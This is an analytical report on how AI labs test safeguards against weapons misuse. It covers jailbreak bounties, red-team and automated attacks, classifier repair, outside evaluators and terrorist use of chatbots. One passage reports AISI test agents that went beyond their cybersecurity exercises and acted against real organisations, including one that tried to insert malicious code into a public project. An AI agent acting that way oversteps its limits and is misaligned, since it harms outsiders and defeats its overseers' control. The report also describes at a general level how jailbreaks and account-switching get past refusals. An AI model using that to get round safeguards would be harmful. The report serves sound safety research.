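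Testers also duplicate one another's work. If half of the 1,000 hours went on ideas that someone else had already tried, only 500 count as independent, and the bound for a 100-hour attacker rises from 26% to 45%. Secrecy makes duplication more likely because hunters are not allowed to tell one another what has failed.

Skill could matter more than hours. AISI's testers made progress in a brief window, while the bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. The testers may have had help or access that the hunters lacked, but their progress is still a reason not to treat all hours as equal. Most would-be attackers are surely less skilled than a selected bounty hunter, so the upper bound on the success rate is too high for them. But the unusually skilled attackers matter most, and only one of them has to succeed. If ten groups each spend 100 hours at the upper-bound rate, the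 chance that at least one succeeds is 95%, and that group can pass the method on.

Real attackers also face defences that a bounty leaves out. A bounty hunter can fail a thousand times without losing access, but a company may close an attacker's account. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and difficult that it can detect them before people use them widely. If the company closed every attacking account after ten hours, the upper bound would fall to 3% per account. However, an attacker could open another account and use everything they had learned on the last one.

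The empty result is therefore useful evidence that Fable 5 had no easily found universal jailbreak at launch. It is much weaker evidence that a skilled group with a few months to work could not find one. It also applies only to the classifiers in place at the time, which Anthropic changed within weeks.

### Rewards and effort

A null result is stronger evidence if skilled people tried hard, which depends partly on the pay. The public challenge produced one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. At that rate, a $35,000 reward averages about $9.50 an hour across everyone who tries, and OpenAI's $50,000 reward about $13.50. These averages are lower if current systems are harder to break. A skilled bounty hunter can expect to earn more than the average, but a professional penetration tester could earn far more from ordinary clients, without the risk of earning nothing.

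Competition makes it more likely that a bounty hunter will go unpaid. In its first three rounds, OpenAI promised the $25,000 only to the first person to succeed, so anyone who succeeded later had to rely on the company's discretion. Anthropic pays for novel jailbreaks, so it avoids paying twice for the same one, but hunters risk earning nothing if someone else has already reported theirs.

Money is evidently not the only motive, since people attacked the public demonstration for two days before Anthropic offered any. They had an interesting puzzle and a chance of recognition, and Anthropic later published the winners' names. Hunters in the private programmes may say that they took part but not what they found. This limits their recognition, a reward that costs the companies nothing.

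Other buyers may compete for the most serious jailbreaks. Anthropic expects criminals who could profit from cyberattacks to put effort into getting round its safeguards. A working cyber jailbreak could be worth more than $50,000 to an extortion gang, though there is little public evidence of such prices. The market for biological jailbreaks is probably smaller, because few people can make money from a pathogen. If a hunter keeps or sells a jailbreak instead of reporting it, the official count stays at zero.

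### Confidentiality and public scrutiny

Anthropic's two bounties differ most in what researchers may publish. In the software programme, Anthropic supports researchers' right to disclose flaws once they have agreed the timing with the company, and it promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. In the safety programme, researchers may not disclose a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed the problem. They must also keep the questions, the models under test and details of the classifiers confidential. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements for its 2025 and April 2026 rounds covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

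There are good reasons for some of this. A repair that stops 99% of attempts with one method still lets 1% through, and a published method gives other people a starting point for variations. Methods can also work on other companies' models, though that is a reason to tell those companies promptly. A hunter who suspects that a jailbreak works elsewhere must ask Anthropic for permission before telling them.

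Much of what outsiders need to know would not help an attacker. After the public challenge, Anthropic released the number of participants, the hours, the prizes and the errors of its automated grader, which had refused to mark about 1% of submissions. It calculated that a better rerun would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. None of this revealed how to make a chemical weapon. The launch announcement for Fable 5 gave the hours and reported that no universal jailbreak had been found, but omitted how many people took part and how close the best of them came.

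Those details would change how strong a test the 1,000 hours were. Five specialists working 200 hours each would test the safeguards against a patient attacker much better than 200 people working five hours each. A company could publish the number of active testers, the hours worked by the most persistent ones and the best partial score without disclosing any of the questions. An outside expert who had signed the same agreement could check the grading.

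### Help that falls short of universal

The bounties count a jailbreak as universal only if it works on every question in the set, but an attacker may not need every answer. If a method has an 80% chance of getting a useful answer to each question, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten in one run is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. It would usually fail the challenge, even though it gets eight useful answers on average. With five questions, the same method would pass 33% of the time. OpenAI's move from ten questions to five could make its challenge easier to win without any change in the model, unless the five are harder.

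Requiring a single method also overlooks cases where an attacker gets useful help by using several. Four entrants in the public challenge got detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, but they found only one universal jailbreak. An attacker who needed those eight answers could have got them just as well with a few separate jailbreaks. Universality still matters because a general method is more likely to work on questions outside the set, but it doesn't measure how much the attacker has already learned.

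A fixed set of questions also leaves gaps in subject matter. Ten questions that test whether a model explains the main steps of making a weapon may not test whether it can work out why a particular attempt failed, which could be the help a struggling novice needs most. If engineers repair the classifiers after each successful report on the same questions, later results may partly reflect how closely the classifiers fit those questions. Changing some of the questions regularly would reduce that risk but make results harder to compare from year to year.

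Partial rewards give hunters a reason to report a method that works on only six questions out of ten. For cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic has drafted a finer scale with five levels, from informational to critical. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Reviewers may raise the result but not lower it, so a narrow jailbreak that exposes one critical flaw in widely used software can still receive a high rating.

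The scale has its own weakness because it measures a jailbroken model's capability against the tools available on the day of the assessment. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, whereas one that does so now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw. This rule is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but as rival models improve, it will lower the score of jailbreaks that still help people attack unrepaired systems. Anthropic's fixed 2023 baseline for biological and chemical weapons avoids this problem.

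## Continuous red teaming before and after release

A red team works to a plan, whereas bounty hunters attack the system a company gives them, using the company's questions, and stop when they like. The team can start months before release, concentrate on one weak part of the defences, and change the questions after each repair. Laboratories use the results to argue that a model's safeguards are strong enough for release, and later to check whether they still are.

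### The cycle

Red teaming starts with a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what he wants to do and what help he lacks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, described the worry as "uplifting a novice terrorist, someone like Timothy McVeigh", according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. McVeigh killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City in 1995. A novice needs explanations and troubleshooting, while a team of specialists may need help with only one hard design problem. Passing a test based on a novice is therefore little evidence that a model would pass one based on specialists.

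Testing a scenario requires the skill to get past a classifier and the expertise to judge whether the answer is correct, and one person may not have both. An AI laboratory can recruit jailbreakers to attack the model and specialists, such as virologists, to write the questions and grade the answers.

The testers attack a near-final version of the model with its safeguards on. The laboratory also puts the same questions to a "helpful-only" model, a version without safeguards, to see what an unprotected answer would contain. Anthropic's graders give a jailbroken answer points for specific details that recur in the unprotected answers. If the helpful-only model regularly mentioned ten details when explaining how to rebuild an engine, and a jailbroken answer contained four of them, it would score 40%. In one of its tests, Anthropic counted answers that scored 50% or more as harmful.

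Instructions can contain the right details and still fail in practice. Britain's AISI checked its scoring of AI-written biology protocols by trying some of them in a laboratory, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Such checks are slow, so most grading still relies on experts or other models to predict what would work.

Engineers then retrain the classifier on the successful attack and on variations of it. They need to retest it on harmless requests, and on new variations in case it has only memorised the reported wording.

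After release, slower and more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that the real-time classifiers missed. Outside firms watch forums and black markets for jailbreak methods on offer. Anything the classifiers or firms find can become the next red-teaming scenario.

A single test before launch covers one combination of model, classifier and product, and any of the three may change within weeks. In its 2025 plan, Anthropic therefore committed to reassessing the safeguards before releasing a significantly different model, using a model in a new kind of product, or offering a new form of access such as fine-tuning, which lets customers train a model further. It would also review its whole argument at least once a year. If something materially weakened the argument, the officer responsible for the policy would have 30 days to investigate and act.

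Red teamers who attack only the public product cannot discover that safeguards are switched off on another access route. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious item in the company's risk report. Most contractors presumably had no interest in pathogens, so the number of chats doesn't measure harm. But Anthropic had promised in May 2025 to keep an inventory of where its models ran and whether the classifiers covered them, which should have revealed the gap much sooner.

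### Who does the attacking

A laboratory's own staff can test a classifier while its design is still easy to change, and they can ask the engineers how it works, but the laboratory decides how much of their work to publish. Contracted specialists add subject knowledge. Anthropic consulted the consulting firm Deloitte and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on its threat scenarios. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* records that its tests have been cited in system cards (the documents laboratories publish about a model's testing) or risk frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Shared tests make results easier to compare, but a gap in SecureBio's questions could recur across the industry.

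Even a large laboratory may rely on very few experts to test its models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's published evidence, estimates that the human tests for chemical and biological weapons may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold, for novel weapons. They objected that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of that conclusion, although it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other risks. They also estimated that human participants in one biological design test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

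Government institutes can use national security information that companies lack, an advantage AISI has cited since 2024. In November 2024 AISI and the American institute now called CAISI published the results of their first joint pre-release test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the institutes' jailbreaks produced "answers that should have been prevented". In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI publishes many of its own results, though its trends report does not name the systems whose safeguards it compares. Laboratories work with AISI voluntarily, so one that disliked the findings could presumably withdraw.

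Automated attackers let red teams make many more attempts. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of machine-generated attempts to make the two models comply with 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successful attacks adapted to the model's previous answers. Model judges can assess this many attempts, but they may count a fluent answer as a success when a chemist would recognise it as useless.

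Adaptation also explains why a defence can look much stronger in its designers' tests than in later ones. In October 2025, researchers including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, VentureBeat reports.

The number of attempts matters as well. VentureBeat gives results for automated attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which succeeded 4.7% of the time when the attacker had one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the success rates for 10 and 100 attempts would be

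$$1-(1-0.047)^{10}\approx 38\%,\qquad 1-(1-0.047)^{100}\approx 99\%$$

The actual rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. The second is 13 times the single-attempt rate but far below 99%, probably because some targets resist almost every attack while others fail quickly. These attacks did not seek help with weapons, but the same problem arises with attacks that do. A system card that reports only single attempts shows little of what a patient attacker can achieve if the company does not close the account first.

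| Tester | Access | What they find best | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory staff | Unreleased models, classifiers, engineers | Weaknesses in new defences, while redesign is cheap | The laboratory |
| Contracted specialists | Enough for an agreed task | Scientific errors and missing steps in a scenario | Mostly the laboratory |
| Government institutes | Models before release, sometimes with classifiers off | Jailbreaks that take expert time; risks to national security | The institute and the laboratory |
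| Automated attackers | Any system that accepts prompts from a program | Variations on a weakness, in large numbers | Whoever runs them |

### The argument for releasing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help a novice make a weapon. Its policy required safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely routes to a weapon and put significant obstacles in each. It rejected a numerical target because there are no solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons. Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that its safeguards met it, but it published its reasoning in enough detail for outsiders to find weak points.

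The human evidence came from the public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers. The four entrants who got answers to all eight questions each spent an estimated 33 hours or more, and 50 on average. After getting seven answers, they still needed at least three more hours to get the last. Successful jailbreaks also produced less detailed answers than the unprotected, helpful-only model, averaging 4.8 points across the eight questions compared with 7.0, though they scored slightly higher on one question. However, the entrants moved on as soon as they reached the pass mark, so an attacker who kept going might have got more.

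Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests for the classifiers it was about to release. It disguised 25 harmful biology questions in about 10,000 ways, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of the attempts. The new classifiers missed 1.7% of the attacks that bounty hunters had used against an early prototype, compared with 6.9% for the older system. These results are good evidence that the new classifiers stopped known attacks, but weaker evidence that they would stop attacks designed specifically against them.

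The classifiers blocked 64.6% and 72.3% of two published sets of questions about dangerous biology. The most hazardous material had been deliberately left out of both sets, so Anthropic did not expect the classifiers to block everything. They blocked 100% of the questions from Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack.

Anthropic also tested how much a working jailbreak would help a novice. It gave 24 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but none in biology, up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the unprotected model did significantly better than the others. The jailbreak group did not do better than the internet search group by a statistically significant margin.

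With eight people in each group, however, such a trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were very large, about 1.5 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the jailbreak. Technical problems also disrupted the jailbreak group's work, so Anthropic gave that group an extra day. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks reduce a model's usefulness as much as this one did.

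### Rapid response

Anthropic's argument depends heavily on how quickly it could repair the classifiers, which it never claimed were unbreakable. To test this, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming in half by date. It used a language model to write variations on the attacks in the first half and trained a new classifier on them. Attacks in the second half then succeeded 0.53% of the time, down from 11%.

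Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The earlier and later attacks came from the same red-teaming exercise, so the later ones probably resembled the earlier ones more than a real attacker's new idea would. The new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of advanced but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%. Anthropic thought that training on more harmless biology would probably reduce this.

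From the difficulty of finding jailbreaks and the speed of repair, Anthropic derived its central estimate. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The share of time $a$ depends on how often such jailbreaks appear, $n$ per day, and how many days $d$ each one lasts:

$$a=n\times d$$

If engineers need five days for each repair, a jailbreak will be under repair 10% of the time when a new one appears every 50 days, and 20% of the time when one appears every 25 days. A single flaw in the basic design that took a month to fix would take up 8% of a year.

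Whether 10% or 20% is low enough depends on how the attacker works. Over a 60-day project, he could expect a working jailbreak on 6 to 12 days. An attacker who could save up his questions might ask several dozen on those days, but one whose next question depends on yesterday's failed experiment might wait weeks for help. The estimate is therefore most reassuring for the case Anthropic considered most likely, a novice who needs continual advice, and much less so for a better-prepared attacker.

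Anthropic considered other routes unlikely, such as finding a universal jailbreak and keeping it secret, buying one, exploiting a vetted user's exemption or stealing the model's weights. To benefit from a secret jailbreak, an attacker would have to find it well before the bounty hunters, the red teamers and everyone who posts jailbreaks online. This argument is reasonable for an average attacker but weaker for a very skilled one, especially if his method is unusual enough that nobody else thinks of it. Anthropic would then depend on its monitoring to notice him.

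Anthropic still organises its case in a similar way. A risk report from 2026 has a section on the availability and repair of universal jailbreaks, followed by one on the other routes.

### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI's findings cast doubt on one part of this argument. By late 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards. If that was also true of Opus 4, Anthropic could not count on jailbreaks to make the model much less useful. AISI does not name the systems, so the two findings may concern different systems or different jailbreaks.

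The effort needed to jailbreak the best-defended systems has risen sharply. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model, but had to develop a new one for the second, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. That is still only about a working day for an expert, though AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

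Most of this improvement is in biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, by the AISI researcher Xander Davies (2025), puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Someone who wants help with another kind of harm may therefore face much weaker defences, even on the same model. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

More capable models are not automatically safer. In an AISI competition with the security company Gray Swan, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the variation to how much money and effort companies put into their defences.

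In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what it would cost to break four models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attempt, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The testers broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, so the cheapest jailbreak probably cost about $140 or less.

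AISI had more success against GPT-5.6. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning some inside information or access that ordinary users lack, which could explain why it succeeded where FAR.AI did not. AISI's result shows that flaws remained at launch, while FAR.AI's shows that they were expensive to find from outside. An attacker would start without inside help, as FAR.AI did, but could gain AISI's advantage if the inside information leaked.

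Fable 5 may be an exception to AISI's record of breaking every system it tests, since the institute reported only progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round. The published results do not show whether longer testing would have produced one. There is no equivalent of the biological comparison for cyber misuse in general, so it is hard to tell how fast the effort needed to find a jailbreak is rising.

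Hours of expert time may also become a poor measure. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once experts have built such a tool, attacking the next system could require mainly computing time. Automation helps defenders too. Anthropic's automated system matched several months of its biological bounties in October, and the company can run it after every repair without recruiting human testers again.

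### Reviewers inside the laboratories

Outside testers can try to break a safeguard, but they usually depend on the company to tell them where else the model runs, what the monitors have caught and which results it left out. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture.

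Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, which the two sides agreed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can say publicly if it considers a redaction excessive. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike banks, which do not choose their examiners, Anthropic chose METR.

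METR had already criticised Anthropic when it had less access to the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was based on drafts and other material that Anthropic supplied. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Embedded staff can question the people who did the work and look for evidence that nobody thought to send them.

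This access to internal systems could also help reviewers find gaps in safeguards against misuse. They might notice that a classifier is not running on some group of chats, which no jailbreaker could discover from outside. But METR's October and November reviews of Anthropic's latest risk report concern misaligned behaviour and automated research, not weapons.

SecureBio has the relevant remit but much less access than METR. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the same report in which Anthropic disclosed the gap in its coverage of contractors' chats. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. METR is in the top tier and SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.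 SecureBio has published a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review.

SecureBio also helped develop several automated tests that Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, according to hugobowne's *SecureBio*. The organisation therefore knows the subject unusually well, but it may be reviewing conclusions that rest partly on its own work. A review by a second organisation that had no part in designing the tests would be a useful check.

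OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, mainly to examine alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. Goodfire will analyse models during training, METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Depending on the task, the assessors can obtain unreleased versions of models, source code and monitoring systems. None of the described tasks is to test whether a malicious user could get help with a weapon.

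The difference matters because a well-aligned model can still be misused. For example, it may help a malicious user who poses as a vaccine researcher. Some of the same monitoring tools might catch both misaligned models and malicious users. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring in three weeks. But that system watches for misbehaving agents, so the exercise did not test how well OpenAI detects malicious customers.

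### Tests that reached real organisations

To measure the most a model can do, testers often switch off its classifiers and give it tools and internet access. At AISI in July 2026, this led to agents (models that act through tools over many steps) going beyond their exercises and acting against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 such cases in 122 attempts by seven models to solve cybersecurity exercises on simulated networks.

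AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates suggest a real difference, but they are hard to compare because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos agent.

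In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it. The activity began on 25 July, three days before general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. AISI then stopped all the runs within an hour.

Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders. AISI gives several reasons why they did, including very hard tasks, errors in some instructions that made the intended solution seem impossible, and unrestricted internet access. Those errors are only part of the explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision soon enough as the models improved.

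OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and Anthropic's models also reached real organisations during cyber evaluations. ITPro links misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to one testing firm, Irregular. A contractor that several laboratories share can spread expertise, but it can evidently also repeat a mistake across the industry.

How far the configuration is to blame remains disputed. According to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic first told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retracted the letter. A bad configuration can explain why an agent was able to reach a real system, but it does not fully explain why the agent carried on when it was dealing with real people, although AISI is unsure how far its agents understood that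 they were.

Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations from 23 July, but this evidently did not stop AISI's runs with Mythos 5, which went wrong two days later. AISI has since tightened its network controls, and testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way, and auditing past tests for incidents it may have missed. It intends to have METR review the incident independently.

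Such controls can make a test less realistic, since a real attacker would have access to the whole internet. Suspending tests is also risky, because a laboratory that does not know how capable its model is may give it safeguards that are too weak, and would then learn about the problem when an attacker exploited it.

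## Documented terrorist use of AI and how much it helped

Pre-release tests show what a model could do for an attacker, but evidence of actual use comes from court files, police statements and interviews. These show that attackers have so far mostly asked ordinary public chatbots about conventional weapons, targets and tactics. There is much less evidence on whether the answers helped them.

### Counting the cases

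The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* on 28 October 2026. The paper counts violent terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America in which the plotters used generative AI to prepare. The count excludes cases in which they used AI only to make or spread propaganda.

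ICCT found 12 such incidents, involving 15 people. Six were foiled plots, and six were completed attacks that killed 12 people and injured at least 46. Eleven of the 12 have occurred since the start of 2025. ChatGPT features in eight, which may reflect its popularity more than any weakness in its safeguards.

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), by the London non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, counts far more cases than ICCT's study. It reports over 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. It came out four months before ICCT's study, so newer cases don't explain the larger total. Tech Against Terrorism uses a broader definition that includes "mass violence", so a school shooting can count even if the killer had no political cause. It also looks beyond Europe and North America. According to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026), Tech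 Against Terrorism says the al-Qaeda-aligned group behind the November 2025 bombing in New Delhi used ChatGPT.

Counts also depend on what qualifies as AI. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes a looser list by MEMRI, an institute that monitors extremist media. That list includes the January 2025 New Orleans attack, in which the man who killed 14 people had used Meta's AI-enabled smart glasses. According to Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, he used them for reconnaissance, which requires a camera but no AI. ICCT must have left this attack out, because its total death toll is 12 and including the attack would have more than doubled it.

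The concentration of cases since 2025 fits other analysts' impressions. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* quotes Militant Wire on a "notable rise" that year in the use of AI to plan and prepare attacks. Some of the rise would have happened even if chatbots were useless to attackers, because more people now use them and investigators have learnt to look for the logs. To work out how much of the rise these changes explain, researchers would need to know the total number of plots and how many of the plotters' devices police searched.

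### Boko Haram's AI units

The most detailed account of an organised group using AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who has studied Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in Nigeria, for almost a decade. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) says she interviewed former members in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 in-person interviews with 27 former members from both of the movement's rival factions.

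The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for help with explosives, captured weapons, battlefield tactics, operational security and reviews of failed attacks. Both factions reportedly set up dedicated AI units that managed paid subscriptions and answered commanders' questions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves and had to pass questions to their superiors. Operatives linked to Islamic State trained selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session.

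An AI unit with written procedures and several trained members might help a group keep more of its expertise when it loses people, though it could not replace all of an engineer's practical experience. Broekaert and Clarke write that the quality of Islamic State's vehicle bombs fell towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its engineers had been killed.

Former Boko Haram members reported stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units. One recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, then learnt with AI's help that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. But losing 30% of a force might lead any commander to reconsider, even without AI. Boko Haram was also deadly long before it had chatbots, and the wider conflict has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist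 Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*.

These are recollections, and Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members may misremember events from two or three years earlier, exaggerate their own importance, or credit the AI with improvements that came from practice. One told her "we believe it knows everything", according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. People with that much faith in a tool are poor judges of how well it worked, though their accounts are good evidence that they used it.

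There are also reasons to take the accounts seriously. Members of two rival factions independently described AI training, and Juelich had spent years building the trust needed for such interviews. She interviewed each person about twice, so she could return to earlier answers and check them. This makes the evidence that Boko Haram used AI routinely fairly strong, though there is only weak evidence of how much it helped.

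About 10 of the 27 people interviewed (37%) connected AI with explosives, according to enikos.gr's *«Ρώτα το Grok»*. The interviewees were not a random sample, and most fighters had no direct access to the tools, so the numbers cannot show how common each use was across the movement.

Only some commanders received training, so researchers could in principle test the benefit better by comparing the units of trained and untrained commanders. They should compare how each unit's casualties and success rate changed after the sessions, because the factions may have chosen their best commanders for training.

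The accounts mainly concern 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about current safeguards. *Boko Haram Uses AI to Make Bombs, Plot Operations* (Aleke, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the use violated its policies, while Google and Anthropic pointed to protections designed to refuse dangerous requests. The companies also said their safeguards had improved considerably since those years, which ASIS International disputes. In 2026 tests, Tech Against Terrorism and the US Government Accountability Office still obtained help with attack scenarios from leading chatbots.

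ICCT says the interviews show how easily terrorist groups can bypass all of the chatbots' guardrails. Juelich's own claim was weaker. In a passage quoted by ADF Magazine, she wrote that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards". Her interviewees described refusals as manageable, and trained users responded to them by seeking outside help or switching between accounts. The refusals may still have slowed trained users down, and may have stopped people without training.

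### Whether the chatbot made a difference

A chatbot in the records of an attack proves use, but uplift depends on what would have happened without it. Let $p_1$ be the chance that a plot succeeds with the chatbot's help, and $p_0$ the chance that the same plot would have succeeded with the best other means. If the chatbot never makes a plot less likely to succeed, the share of successful chatbot-assisted attacks that would otherwise have failed is

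$$\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

Suppose a chatbot raises an attack's chance of success from 40% to 50%. Then 20% of the successful attacks, or about one of ICCT's six, would have failed without it. If the chance is 50% with or without the chatbot, none would have. Neither probability can be calculated from ICCT's cases. Six of the 12 incidents were completed attacks, but that does not give $p_1$, the chance of success with a chatbot, because nobody knows how many other chatbot users abandoned their plots before anyone noticed.

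The assumption that chatbots never hinder a plot may also be wrong. A false answer can waste an attacker's time, and a saved conversation can help police find and convict him. On the other hand, the formula ignores attacks that would have succeeded without a chatbot but killed fewer people.

Individual cases are hard to judge for the same reason. In the Delhi bombing, an Indian charge sheet of May 2026 alleges that the main accused learnt about making an explosive device from both YouTube and ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. Even if the allegation is true, YouTube alone might have been enough. tportal's *'Sretno i sigurno pucanje!'* reports that a 16-year-old in Pirkkala, Finland, allegedly used a chatbot to write a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls at a school in 2025. A knife attack requires little technical knowledge, so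 if the chatbot mattered, it probably helped him organise his ideas or strengthened his resolve. Trials that measure technical skill would not detect that kind of influence.

Many terrorism scholars think the danger is overstated. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that terrorist groups tend to avoid experiments, because a failed one can expose the network or kill its members. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and groups already know how to use them. Much of what a chatbot can add is already online, and many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor logistics or other problems that better information cannot fix. CSIS therefore expects AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, but does not expect a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told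 Modern Ghana that AI was a "force multiplier", more likely to make groups better at existing types of attack than to produce new ones.

Juelich agrees that no known case has reached the catastrophic threshold, but argues that small gains add up and can eventually produce new capabilities. Former members told her that AI had played an important part in learning to use drones as weapons. CSIS concedes that small improvements matter where a capable group already carries out many attacks, and Broekaert and Clarke also expect small efficiencies to compound.

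Help at several stages of an attack can compound. If an attack has to succeed at five separate stages, and a chatbot increases the chance of success at each by a tenth, the overall chance rises by a factor of $1.1^5\approx 1.61$, or 61%. If the chatbot helps at only two stages, because the others depend on money, nerve or materials, the increase is 21%. Even that smaller increase would mean many additional deaths if a group attacks every week, but it would usually not change the outcome for a person who attempts one attack in his life.

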